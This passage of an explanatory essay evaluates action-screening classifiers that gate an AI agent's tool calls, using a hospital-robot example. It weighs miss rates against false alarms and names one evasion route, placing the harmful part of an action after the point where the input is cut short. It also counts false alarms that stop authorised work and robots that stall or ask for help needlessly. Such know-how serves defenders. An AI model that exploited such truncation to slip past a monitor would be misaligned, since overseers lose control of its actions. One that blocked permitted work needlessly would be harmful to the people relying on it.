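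At an interruption rate of 4.8%, a detector would still stop about 4,800 of the 100,000 actions in the hospital example. The rate in ordinary work might be lower, because Beno deliberately included harmless actions that looked dangerous. It might be higher, because Jev interrupted 4 of 60 harmless actions (6.7%) in a later set of scenarios, where it detected 95.6% of hazards.

These rates come from test cases that language models wrote and labelled, not from live use, because customers' tool calls are private. The study also didn't establish how well the classifiers withstand attacks. When Beno cut very long actions to a fixed length, 19 of 21 models lost between 9 and 39 percentage points of recall, although this test used only 20 actions. If a product shortens its input this way, an attacker could put the harmful part at the end.

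The main results also concern hazards, and the classifier didn't receive the user's request, so it could correctly flag a deletion as hazardous even if the user had asked for it. A perfect score on this test would therefore not show whether the agent had stayed within its authority.

### Where zero is a reasonable goal

Zero misses is a sensible design goal for a short list of irreversible actions. For the hospital robot, these might include releasing medicine and unlocking a controlled-drug cabinet. Software can recognise these actions from the command itself, without judging what anyone meant. They are also a small part of the robot's work. If 200 of the 100,000 actions release a package, checking every release against a signed mission means 200 automatic checks. Even if a person had to confirm each one, that would mean far fewer interruptions than the general detector's 1,000 false alarms.

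If the robot never needs an action, the designer can remove the function or add a physical lock. None of this proves that the miss rate is zero, since a test with no misses only sets an upper limit on that rate. But the designer can investigate any miss as a fault in the system, without debating whether the rate was acceptable.

It must also be safe to refuse any action on the list. A robot that isn't allowed to release a package can keep holding it, but a drone with a failing battery can't wait for permission to land.

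For everything else, a single miss rate isn't enough to judge a gate. A useful report would include:

- the miss and false-alarm rates at the same threshold, with the number of trials behind each
- the expected number of alarms per day in actual use, and how many of them would be real
- the tasks that the robot failed to finish or finished late, including those where it stalled or called for help unnecessarily
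- the joint miss rate of all the layers, and whether a referral to a person counts as a catch
- the results against an attacker who adapts to the gate.

With these figures, a hospital can compare gates by the harm their mistakes cause. Suppose one gate has 99% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate, and another has 95% recall and a 0.1% false-alarm rate. Over 100,000 actions, 10 of them unauthorised, the first gate would miss 0.4 fewer unauthorised actions on average and stop 900 more authorised ones. The first gate is better only if one miss does more harm than about 2,250 false alarms.
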